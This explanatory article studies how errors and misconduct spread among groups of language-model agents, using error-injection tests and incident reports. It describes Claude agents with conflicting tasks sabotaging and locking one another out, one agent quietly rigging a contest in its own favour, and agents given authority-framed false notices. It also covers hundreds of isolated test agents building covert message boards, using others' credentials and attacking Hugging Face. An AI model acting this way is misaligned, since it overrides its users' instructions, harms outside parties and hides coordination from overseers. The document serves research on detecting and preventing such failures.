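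In the example with 100 players, suppose each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another. A restart ends the punishment just as the end of the game would, and the punishment needs about an 89% chance of lasting into each further round. Restarts can therefore happen in about one round in ten, because 0.99 × 0.90 is about 0.89. After a mistake, the restart signal has about an even chance of coming within seven rounds. By the seventh, though, about 74 players are defecting, so the group still loses a good deal from each mistake.

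The restarts also need to be unpredictable. If a restart came every tenth round, a player could defect in the round just before it and avoid punishment.

According to Pei, cooperation under Ellison's rule survives independent mistakes if they are rare enough. The rule works less well when one agent always defects, because that agent starts a new collapse after every restart. Other players may conclude from their own matches that there are many such agents, and then a restart gives them no reason to cooperate. A restart among AI agents would have the same weakness if one of them were permanently faulty.

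Ellison also found a way to do without the signal. Players treat the rounds as several separate games played in rotation. With eleven games, for example, rounds 1, 12, 23 and so on belong to the first game, and players punish a defection only in the game where it occurred. One mistake then ends cooperation in one round in eleven instead of in all of them. But nothing restores cooperation in a game once it has ended, so further mistakes eventually end it in the other games too.

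To compare such rules, designers need to know the payoffs that agents can expect once a collapse has begun. Camera and Gioffré (2013) derive formulas for these payoffs in *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria*, and these formulas replace the round-by-round averages used above.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's August 2026 study included a test that gave language-model agents conflicting tasks. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, were told to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine. One was told to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript, and none of them initially had any information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed each episode for four hours.

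Each agent's ordinary work got in the way of the others'. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They locked one another out, shut down one another's programs and disguised what they were doing. Their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on, which suggests a gain above 1, whereas tit-for-tat only matches what it receives. Some agents considered the consequences. One running on the model Mythos Preview noted in its reasoning that locking the others out might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against the risk of an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

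This is the same kind of misreading that starts a quarrel between two tit-for-tat agents, but those agents could both do well if they forgave the mistake. The three Claude agents could not all succeed, even if they understood one another perfectly, because the program could not end up in three languages. The experiment therefore shows how agents escalate an existing conflict, but does not show that one misunderstanding can wreck a group whose tasks are compatible. To test that, researchers could give the agents compatible tasks and have one of them accidentally overwrite another's work.

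Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent settled the matter by locking the others out, by passivity if all but one agent gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of runs unsettled |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
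| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by force first and then a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, in some runs after one agent had first used force |

According to Anthropic, agents escaped the conflict when they realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then apologised in notes attached to their work, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to step in. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do and kept escalating.

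Newer models may still be unsafe to leave together, despite the 98% figure. Agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. On a live system, a lockout could do damage before the truce. Designers who repeat the test should record the worst event in each run as well as the outcome.

The figures also do not measure how often such conflicts occur in practice. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the researchers planted the conflict and gave the agents full administrative rights, two conditions that rarely coincide in normal use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but it gives no details. The company tested only Claude models, always three copies of the same one. Copies tend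 to act alike, so an agent ready to escalate faced two others just as ready.

The commentary's main objection is that a truce between agents may not be a good result for the people who gave them their tasks. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. In one of these runs, the Rust agent proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win, and it took care not to appear to be choosing measures that favored it. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and dropped their users' instructions. Because the tasks were incompatible, two of the three users were bound to be disappointed, but the agents decided which two without asking any of them.

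## Testing whether language-model agents pass on errors or correct them

An agent can also spread an error without any conflict, by treating another agent's false statement as fact. Designers can measure this with error injection, in which they give one agent a known error and track what reaches the others. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives the usual reason for injecting faults: many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for on a live system.

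### The test step by step

Yu and colleagues developed a version of the test that leads from single agents to the final answer. With one gain per agent, it works like this:

1. Choose tasks with known answers. Run the whole group of agents on each task and keep every message.
2. Run each task again with the same settings, but with one error in one agent's input. Yu and colleagues changed a single name, relation, date or quantity and left the rest of the text alone.
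3. For each agent, score how much its input differs between the two runs, from 0 (no difference) to 1. Do the same for its output.
4. Estimate the agent's gain by comparing output differences with input differences over many tasks.
5. Multiply the gains along each path to the final answer, then add up the products.
6. Use the result to predict the final difference on new tasks, then run those tasks and check.

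For example, suppose a reader agent extracts figures from a company report, an analyst interprets them and a writer summarises the analysis. The designer changes one revenue figure in the reader's copy, so the reader's input differs by 0.40. Its output differs by 0.36, a gain of 0.9. The analyst also has a correct copy of the report, so its total input differs by only 0.18. But it bases several conclusions on the false figure, and its output differs by 0.27, a gain of 1.5. The writer receives only the analysis, and its summary differs by about 0.22.

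The error has roughly halved overall, but that total doesn't show that the analyst amplifies errors. The analyst would have done more damage without the second copy of the report. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate separately how a message changes the next agent's input and how that agent responds to the change. In this example, the designer could rewrite the analyst's instructions or give the writer a copy of the report too.

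The clean run does not have to be correct, because the test measures what the injected error changes. But language models normally choose words partly at random, so two clean runs can differ too. Yu and colleagues set this randomness to zero when they measured gains. A designer should still run the clean version twice. If the two clean runs differ by 0.10 at some agent and the injected run differs from a clean one by 0.12, the error explains very little of the difference.

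Yu and colleagues settled on about 100 measurements per agent. In a check that used a simpler measure of difference, increasing the number of measurements from five to 100 reduced the uncertainty in the estimates to 19–24% of its original level. Going to 150 reduced it only to 16–19%. These reductions are close to what random sampling alone would produce, so about 100 measurements is a reasonable starting point for other systems.

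Software for parts of the test already exists. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that injects faults into messages between agents, calls to the language model and calls to other tools. It saves matching records of runs with and without injected faults, but users have to compare them themselves. MAS-FIRE, by Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), includes a broader range of faults, and *When Messages Go Wrong* mentions faulty communication as one of them. According to Yu and colleagues' comparison of methods, MAS-FIRE covers controlled faults, different topologies and recovery, but it does not use graded scores or combine measurements of single agents into a prediction. It therefore seems better suited to finding which faults break a system than to estimating gains.

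### Mistakes in scoring

An agent often has to repeat an error to point it out. The message "the booking agent has the wrong airport, LGW" contains the wrong airport, and a careless scorer will count that against the agent that wrote it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this problem in a test where a planner, a booking agent and an adviser prepared a trip for two travellers. A designer who scored messages this way could replace the agent that was best at spotting errors.

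The same test had a second weakness. Its clean runs contained no injected errors, but the booking agent's history and goals still named the wrong airport. If some of the error is already present in the clean run, injecting it changes less, and the agents look more resistant than they are.

Most of these tests use a language model as the scorer, so the scorer also needs testing. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 grade 200 pairs of answers, then compared cheaper models with their joint judgment. The cheaper models they singled out scored 0.87 for agreement on factual errors but only 0.60 on hallucinations, where 1 is perfect agreement. Grades for whether an answer was faithful to its sources varied noticeably with the grading model and the wording of the prompt.

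That check doesn't cover the study's main predictions, which rest on an earlier scoring method. In that method, the scorer could see notes about the injected error, though it had instructions not to treat them as evidence. Knowing where to look may have led the scorer to give agents along the path more similar scores, which could have made the predictions look more accurate than they were. A designer should hide these notes from the scorer.

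### Where the comparison with traffic holds and where it fails

A false statement passes along a chain of agents much as a slowdown passes along a line of cars, reaching the last one only through those in between. In both cases, the designer can measure how much each agent amplifies or reduces a deviation, then combine these gains to find the most exposed arrangement. This linear calculation assumes that doubling a deviation doubles its effect. But false claims have no single measure of size, as slowdowns do in km/h, and a larger error can have a smaller effect. Changing 1912 to 1913 is a small edit, but it makes the answer wrong if the question asks for the year. Changing 1912 to 1012 is a larger error, but it may do less harm because the next agent is more likely to notice it.

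A language-model agent can also reject a claim outright. If three drivers in a row each pass on half of a slowdown, one eighth of it reaches the end every time. If three agents in a row each have a 50% chance of adopting a false claim, the whole claim gets through in one run out of eight on average, and none of it gets through in the others. The average effect is the same, but if the last agent transfers money, it could make a wrong transfer whenever the whole claim gets through. Designers should therefore record how often the complete error arrives, as well as the average score.

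Agents can also make errors when nothing has disturbed them. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three things a receiving agent can do: pass on an error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For each exchange, its method estimates the effect of a correct sender and the effect of an incorrect sender. A single gain covers only the effect of an incorrect sender.

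An agent that ignores messages from other agents has a gain of zero, but it also ignores their corrections, so a low gain is not always good. One way to detect this is to reverse the test by putting an error in the agent's draft, sending it a correct message and checking whether it fixes the error.

### How well the gains of single agents predict the group

Yu and colleagues tested their method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They used six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a debate, a vote and a mesh. The method ranked combinations of arrangement, type of error and where the error entered. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation ranged from 0.83 to 0.85 across the three models they used.

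For comparison, they tried predicting the final change with a single gain for the whole group, but the correlation was only between 0.04 and 0.27. A single gain is therefore almost useless for predicting the final change in a system of language-model agents, though it works tolerably for a line of similar cars.

The predicted sizes were much less accurate. On the scale from 0 to 1, they were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the best method that left out the individual agents. In another test on ten subjects, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For questions about photosynthesis it was 0.82, but the average error in size was 0.39. A designer can use the method to decide which arrangement to prefer or which agent to protect, but not to guarantee that an error will stay below some limit. The scores also measure how much the output changes, not the probability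 that the answer is wrong.

How much accuracy fell depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. With the same factual error in the shared input, one model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a group that revised its work after feedback.

The average loss of 2 to 4 points from an error given to one agent is also less reassuring at these low starting levels, because an error cannot spoil an answer that was already wrong. A group that answers 36% of questions correctly and loses 3 points has lost one in twelve of its correct answers. A test designer should choose tasks that the group nearly always gets right without the error, so that there are more correct answers for the error to spoil.

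### Repairing one chosen agent

The measurements can also show which agent to repair. Yu and colleagues subtract the part of each agent's decline that earlier agents explain, then pick the agent with the largest remainder. The agent whose output has changed most is often a poor choice, because it may only be reacting to a bad message. Suppose a researcher's score falls by 0.6 and a writer's falls by 0.8, and the researcher accounts for 0.7 of the writer's decline. If no earlier agent explains the researcher's decline, the remainders are 0.6 for the researcher and 0.1 for the writer, so the researcher should be repaired first.

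To test this, Yu and colleagues switched off one or two agents in each of the six arrangements by telling them to produce only a placeholder. They then used each method to select one agent and restored that agent's normal instructions. Accuracy was about 17% with agents switched off and about 31% after they restored the agent their own method selected, compared with 32% when every agent worked normally. Accuracy was lower when they instead restored the agent with the largest change. In a separate test, their method identified the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest change.

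A switched-off agent is easier to find than one that fluently states a falsehood, because its output has no substance. The scorer only checked whether each message made a substantive contribution, so it would have passed a confident false answer. The repair test therefore supports the way the method separates an agent's own fault from what it receives, but does not show that the method can find the source of a copied error.

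Yu and colleagues also used their measurements to choose one agent to receive documents retrieved for the question. Compared with giving the agents no extra documents, this raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). It used 55–60% as many tokens as giving the documents to every agent. These runs contained no injected errors, so the gain in accuracy mostly reflects better information.

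### A model of how agents adopt a claim

Xie and colleagues avoid the problem of an error's size by tracking one claim and asking only whether each agent has adopted it. An agent counts as an adopter if it states the claim or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim to reject it. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim at round $t$. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_j\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

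where the product covers all the agents whose messages agent $i$ receives. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the chance that one adopter persuades a reader in one round, and the correction rate $\delta$ is the chance that an adopter drops the claim. With a $\beta$ of 0.37, an agent that reads one adopter has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in that round. If it reads four adopters, the chance that none of them persuades it is $0.63^4$, or 16%, so it adopts the claim with a probability of 84%. With a $\delta$ of 0.025, an adopter keeps the claim for 40 rounds on average.

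Xie and colleagues fitted these rates to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Agents reached at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves differed from the measured ones by only about 3 to 7 percentage points. But each fit used two adjustable rates to match just four later rounds, so a close fit was not hard to achieve.

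A bigger problem is that these trials involved no false claims. The researchers injected a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as reached if it reproduced the codeword exactly. An agent has no reason to correct a codeword, so a $\delta$ near zero is unsurprising. The fits show that the equation can describe copying through a network, but they provide little evidence about how often agents correct each other's mistakes.

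Xie and colleagues also fitted the equation to records of attacks that used actual false claims. The correction rate stayed at 0.02 or below, but the transmission rate ranged from 0.22 to 0.985 depending on the software that ran the agents, and the equation's typical error rose to about 17 points. A designer using the equation will need to estimate $\beta$ from their own system, with a claim that its agents could plausibly believe or reject.

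The shortcut that Xie and colleagues derive from the equation fails for one-way chains. It predicts early growth if $\beta$ times the spectral radius of the connections is greater than $\delta$. This works for the star, where the spectral radius is 2, and for the mesh, where it is 4. A one-way chain has no loops, so its spectral radius is zero, and the product is also zero, which is less than the $\delta$ of 0.005. The shortcut therefore predicts that the codeword will not spread in a one-way chain, but it reached 92% of the agents.

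The full equation does not have this fault, because it tracks the claim from agent to agent. Each adopter in the chain keeps the codeword and can try to pass it on again in the next round, so coverage can grow without a loop. For a chain, a designer should therefore run the equation round by round or sum over paths. Xie and colleagues call the shortcut a heuristic and say that it does not guarantee safety in deployment.

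### A false notice in one agent's instructions

Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks (ready-made software for building groups of agents). Each group had three or four agents, including some assigned to review the others' work. The researchers put an outdated but plausible notice about moving to a new data source in the standing instructions of one agent at the point where work entered the group. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the notice in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, 89% of agents did on average.

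This shows that a reviewer doesn't necessarily stop an error. But a reviewer without access to the real data source could hardly have known that the notice was out of date, and an agent is supposed to follow its standing instructions. The experiment measures what happens when a trusted source is wrong, which is a real danger when somebody forgets to update a configuration. It is a poor guide to how agents treat a doubtful remark from another agent.

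Xie and colleagues also inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether the group's final product contained it. They ran each combination of framework and task type 60 times. In nearly every combination, the bare claim appeared in the final product in few or no runs. The exception was the framework MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, where it appeared in 47% of runs.

The infection rate rose sharply when the researchers made the claim sound authorised, with phrases such as "per company policy". It reached between 85% and 100% in five of the frameworks, and between 32% and 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. Presenting the claim as an urgent security fix had about the same effect. Traffic differs in this respect, because the reason a driver gives for slowing down doesn't change the size of the slowdown.

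Testing with one injected sentence is therefore not enough, because the same agents may reject a claim stated plainly but accept it when it comes with a false reference to an administrator. The test should include the forms of authority that agents will meet in use, such as messages from a manager, quotations from policy and security warnings.

### Errors that shrank along a chain

In *Hallucination Cascade*, the agents' own errors shrank as answers passed from one agent to the next. The experiment used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B in 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, on ten subjects from the Roman Empire to machine learning. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported them. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent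 to 0.272 for the third.

The fall does not come only from correction. The study's average score for LLaMA-3-70B, 0.272413, matches the third agent's score to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's average exactly matches the average for the first agents. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have always come first and LLaMA-3-70B third in these runs. If LLaMA-3-70B makes fewer unsupported claims, the score would have fallen even if the model had ignored the other two agents.

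A separate comparison of agent orders gives some evidence that the agents helped each other. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, well below the score of about 0.42 that GPT-5.3 got when it answered first. Chains that ended with LLaMA-3-70B finished at 0.263 and 0.271. Both the earlier answers and the choice of the last model seem to matter, but measuring how much each contributed would require LLaMA-3-70B's score when it works alone.

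The ratio of the last score to the first, about 0.64, includes errors that later agents make themselves, so it is not strictly a gain. If the last agent ignored its colleagues and always scored 0.27, the ratio would still be 0.64, but the gain would be zero because the agent passed on none of the earlier error. Measuring the gain takes a second run with a worse first answer. If raising the first score from 0.42 to 0.52 raises the last one from 0.27 to 0.29, the gain is 0.2. The study's design includes runs with planted errors, but its tables do not report them separately.

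The experiment also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% of them and made another 19% less wrong. They left 21% as false as before and made 7% worse. Another 11% disappeared, and in about 4% of cases an agent spoiled or removed a correct claim.

An agent can lower the hallucination score by deleting false claims without correcting any. If four claims out of ten are false and an agent deletes two of the false ones, the share of false claims falls from 40% to 25%. This may partly explain why factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% along the chain while the hallucination score improved so much. A designer who rewards agents only for a low hallucination score may get shorter, vaguer answers.

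### Why the results differ

The findings range from near-total spread to a clear decline because the experiments asked different questions.

| Study | Error | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | False notice in one agent's instructions | Agents that adopted it | 100% in five frameworks, 89% in one |
| Xie and colleagues | Bare false claim in a message | Final products that contained it | Near zero in most cases, 47% in one |
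| Xie and colleagues | False claim with a reference to authority | Final products that contained it | 85–100% in five frameworks, 32–52% in one |
| Yu and colleagues | Changed fact in one agent's input | Loss of correct answers | 2–4 percentage points on average |
| *Hallucination Cascade* | The agents' own errors | Hallucination score along the chain | Fell from 0.42 to 0.27 |

Trust in the source probably explains most of the contrast within Xie and colleagues' results. In CrewAI, every agent adopted the notice in the instructions, but a bare claim in a message reached the final product in at most about 3% of runs. The comparison isn't exact, because the notice and the claims differed in content, and one experiment counted agents while the other counted final products. But with the same tasks and measure, adding a few words of authority to a message also raised the infection rate sharply.

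Counting how often agents adopt an error also gives higher figures than counting wrong answers. An agent may repeat a false date that has no bearing on the question, or the group may outvote the one agent that received the error. Xie and colleagues' first experiment would count both cases as spread, even though they would not lower the accuracy that Yu and colleagues measured. A designer needs both measures, because a false claim that does no harm in one task may remain in a shared file and cause a later one to fail.

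Planted errors also differ from natural ones. Yu and colleagues planted fluent errors and left the surrounding text intact, so there were few clues that anything was wrong. A model's own mistakes are probably more varied, and some will be easy for a different model to spot.

Whether an error gets corrected also depends on whether the next agent can find the right answer itself. In *Hallucination Cascade*, each agent had the original question, and subjects such as photosynthesis are familiar to any large model. In Hammond and colleagues' experiment with news articles, by contrast, errors built up with every rewrite. A model can't restore a detail of a news story from general knowledge once an earlier rewrite has lost it. Giving every agent the original source may therefore prevent more errors than asking it to be careful, although a mistake in that source would reach them all.

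### Which models the tests cover

Yu and colleagues ran their agents on three of Alibaba's Qwen models: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded answers in the check on scoring, and GPT-5.6 also helped write some of the test questions, but neither ran any of the agents. *Hallucination Cascade* used GPT-5.3 alongside two older open models. Xie and colleagues name GPT-4o-mini as part of their defence but do not appear to name the model behind their agents, so it is hard to tell how far their figures apply to current systems.

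Stronger models may well reject more false claims, but the evidence here is mixed. Qwen3.5-122B gave the most correct answers in every arrangement when no error was introduced, yet its accuracy fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when all its agents received the same factual error. A more capable model may also follow instructions more closely, even when they include a false notice.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested groups that mix models from different families or groups whose connections change as they work. When connections can change, an agent may decide during the task whom to ask for help, so a designer can't know in advance which paths to add up the gains along. The designer can still run the test, but would have to repeat it often enough to see which paths the agents usually take, and again after changing a model or its instructions.

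## Telling a spreading failure from a simultaneous one

When many agents fail at about the same time, the right remedy depends on whether one failure caused the others. Cutting links between agents helps only against a cascade, while using different kinds of agents helps mostly against a common cause.

Suppose three agents check the same claims and each misses 10% of the false ones. If they miss them independently, 0.1% of false claims get past all three. But if the three are copies of one model, and half of each copy's misses come from a shared weakness, about 5% get past all three, fifty times as many. Replacing two of the copies with unrelated models could remove most of the difference. Variety does less to prevent a cascade. Motorway traffic still jams, for example, even though drivers have different cars and habits.

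### Three tests

The order in which agents fail is usually the easiest evidence to get. In a cascade, an agent fails only after it has received something from an agent that failed earlier. Suppose twenty agents each read their messages every ten minutes, at different times. Only about two of them read their messages in a given minute, so if fifteen fail within the same minute, the failure can't have spread between them.

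The order of failures can be misleading, though. Drivers who enter a bank of fog brake one after another from front to back, just as they do in a cascade, but they all brake at the same point on the road. In a jam that moves backwards, each driver brakes further back than the one ahead. A cascade can also look simultaneous, apart from the one agent that failed first, because a message from a hub can reach hundreds of agents at once. It is still a cascade when choosing a remedy, since removing the message would have saved the others.

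A stronger test is to run the same agents on the same tasks without any messages. If a proportion $p_0$ fails in isolation and a proportion $p_1$ fails when connected, the links account for this share of the failures:

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If 30% of agents fail alone and 90% fail together, two thirds of the failures in the group are due to spreading. This assumes that messages only do harm. If agents also correct one another, the estimate understates how much failure spreads. The test also needs enough isolated agents. If ten run alone and none fails, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, because ten agents with that rate would all succeed about one time in twenty.

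A designer can also check whether failures follow the links between agents. Suppose that 8 of the 10 agents that read a failed agent's messages also fail, compared with 3 of the 20 that don't read them. This is good evidence of spread if the designer decided whose messages each agent would read. It is much weaker evidence if the agents chose for themselves, because agents that were already going wrong may have chosen to read each other's messages.

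Shared details can help to trace a failure from one agent to another, but only if the agents would be unlikely to invent those details separately. The random codeword that Xie and colleagues planted is such a detail. Agents that run on the same model, however, may each come up with the same unusual phrase on their own.

### How alike copies of one model can be

Anthropic's August 2026 study of Claude agents includes several examples of such similarity. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a computer game, 30 agents on the same model came online at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If the 30 agents had picked at random from just ten names, about three would have chosen each.

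The branch name alone does not rule out copying, since agents that share a repository can usually see each other's branches. A writing workshop provides cleaner evidence. Several agents, across more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although Anthropic had given them no guidance on the subject. Agents in one run presumably could not read stories from another, so this amounts to the isolation test and suggests that the title came from the shared model.

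In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which computes images by following rays of light, or a compiler that could compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures. The agents could communicate, so some may have borrowed their project idea from another agent.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their payoffs. When defection spreads through retaliation, one agent defects first and the others follow at least a round later. Making these agents more forgiving would not have prevented the collapse, since none of them was responding to a defection.

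These are all selected examples, and Anthropic does not give rates across many runs. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. But it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research.

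Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a common cause was plausible. But a failure could also have spread through the message board. The incident is easier to diagnose if one considers the agents' use of the board separately from the attack.

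### Why the agents built a message board

Different agents seem to have come up with the idea of a message board independently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an earlier board that agents had built during training in May and June. OpenAI's staff wiped it in early July as a side effect of repairing the service it ran on. The cybersecurity test resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were leaving messages for one another again. According to METR's reconstruction, agents started two boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first.

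Wiping the board was an accidental test of what happens when the links disappear. The behaviour came back even though the old messages could no longer influence anyone. Training is one likely common cause. OpenAI's technical report says that agents had occasionally learned to improvise channels in training runs with no approved way to communicate, and that training then reinforced the habit. The research model had also been in training while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned the behaviour then and kept it after the messages were gone.

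Agents from another developer have done something similar. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute. Copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which had presumably never seen OpenAI's board, used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

Task difficulty was a second common cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. According to OpenAI, these 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Hard tasks and longer reasoning could have led each agent to the board without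 any encouragement from others.

Once the second board existed, its use did spread through messages. METR counts 53 agents that had posted within three hours of the first message, and 76 within six hours. The agent that wrote the first message concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, when in fact its own message had set them off. A participant's explanation is therefore weak evidence about whether something spread.

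METR also traced how agents came to use personal mailboxes on the board, and found both parallel invention and copying. One agent created a mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. Some hours after that, a further agent looked at an existing mailbox, noted in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention, and made its own. A count of mailboxes over time would have shown only an increase, so METR had to read what each agent had seen beforehand to tell invention from copying.

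### Why hundreds joined the attack

The timing of the attack fits a cascade. Early on 11 July one agent found a method that worked, a second confirmed it and posted its results, and hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined, some perhaps only briefly. (The 700 attackers are a smaller share, about 58%, of the 1,200 agents that used the board at any point in the period.)

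A posted method can spread without changing what any agent is willing to do. An agent that had been willing to attack Hugging Face for days, but didn't know how, would also join just after the method appeared. The order of events shows that the messages gave agents the means. It is harder to establish whether the messages also made agents more willing.

Some agents did refer to what others were doing. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Even this agent gave two reasons, and the first, that the task was impossible, would have influenced it even if it had been alone.

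METR also had AI agents classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared access or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
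| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The most common motives would have applied to an isolated agent too. The last two motives depend on other agents, so messages probably influenced at least a fifth of this sample. The list has no category for agents that took their peers' behavior as permission, so nobody knows how many reasoned like the one that wrote "peers doing it".

The clearest sign that messages changed behaviour comes from individual agents that changed course after reading one. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating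 a person to get access), and the first dropped it. Both agents changed their decisions while their model and task stayed the same. However, the investigators selected these cases, so the cases do not show how often messages changed an agent's decision.

### Were the agents already misbehaving?

Anderson cautions that it is still unclear how strong the spread was. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents may have been easy to influence, because the board helped them justify what they were already doing. Anderson suggests that this may also explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to report the group.

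The 90% figure could reflect which agents the board attracted. If it attracted only agents that would have attacked any useful target, nearly all of them would have joined without persuasion, while agents picked at random and shown the same messages might mostly have refused. Some agents read the board and left because they considered the activity unethical, so its readers were not all equally willing. But those refusals do not show how the other agents would have behaved alone.

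The evidence lacks a comparison with isolated agents. METR's transcripts come from agents that had used the board, because OpenAI selected them by searching for signs of contact with it. An incident in May partly fills this gap. An agent in a training run used someone else's access token to look for a missing file on Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes this to the agent's own failed searches and does not mention advice from a peer. As far as anyone can tell, then, at least one agent took a similar but much smaller step without being led into it.

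A proper test would restart many agents from the moment before they first read the board. Some would see the original messages, others an empty board, and others a board on which most agents refused to attack. If the agents with an empty board attacked as often as those that saw the original messages once they had the same method, the common causes would be enough to explain the incident. Nobody can currently run this test on the main model because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and closed it to its own researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

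The investigation may also have suffered from a common cause. METR's team could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The team found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They did not notice any deliberately misleading analysis, but could not rule it out. A different model might have had different blind spots. Anderson similarly advises that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family.

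One event in the incident looks purely simultaneous. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The agents that stopped belonged to batches with different starting times, and METR did not see agents discussing a point at which many would run out of budget. METR therefore thinks that an outside process ended their runs. The attack then slowed sharply. Many ordinary participants had stopped at the same moment as the coordinators, so activity would have fallen anyway, and the slowdown doesn't show that removing the coordinators stopped the attack.

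### Other evidence of spread between agents

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, reports unsafe practices spreading between agents in a live laboratory setting. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with language-model agents that had lasting memory, email, chat and control of their own files. Some of these interactions were deliberately hostile. The eleven cases presented also include uncontrolled use of resources and a partial takeover of a system.

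A case study can establish that a failure spread in one instance if its records show that an agent behaved safely, received a message from another agent, and then copied that agent's unsafe practice. It can't show how often this would happen. Where researchers also talk to the agents, they could be a common cause. If the same person persuades two agents to take the same unsafe step, neither has copied the other. Telling these cases apart requires records of the agents' conversations with people as well as their messages to each other.

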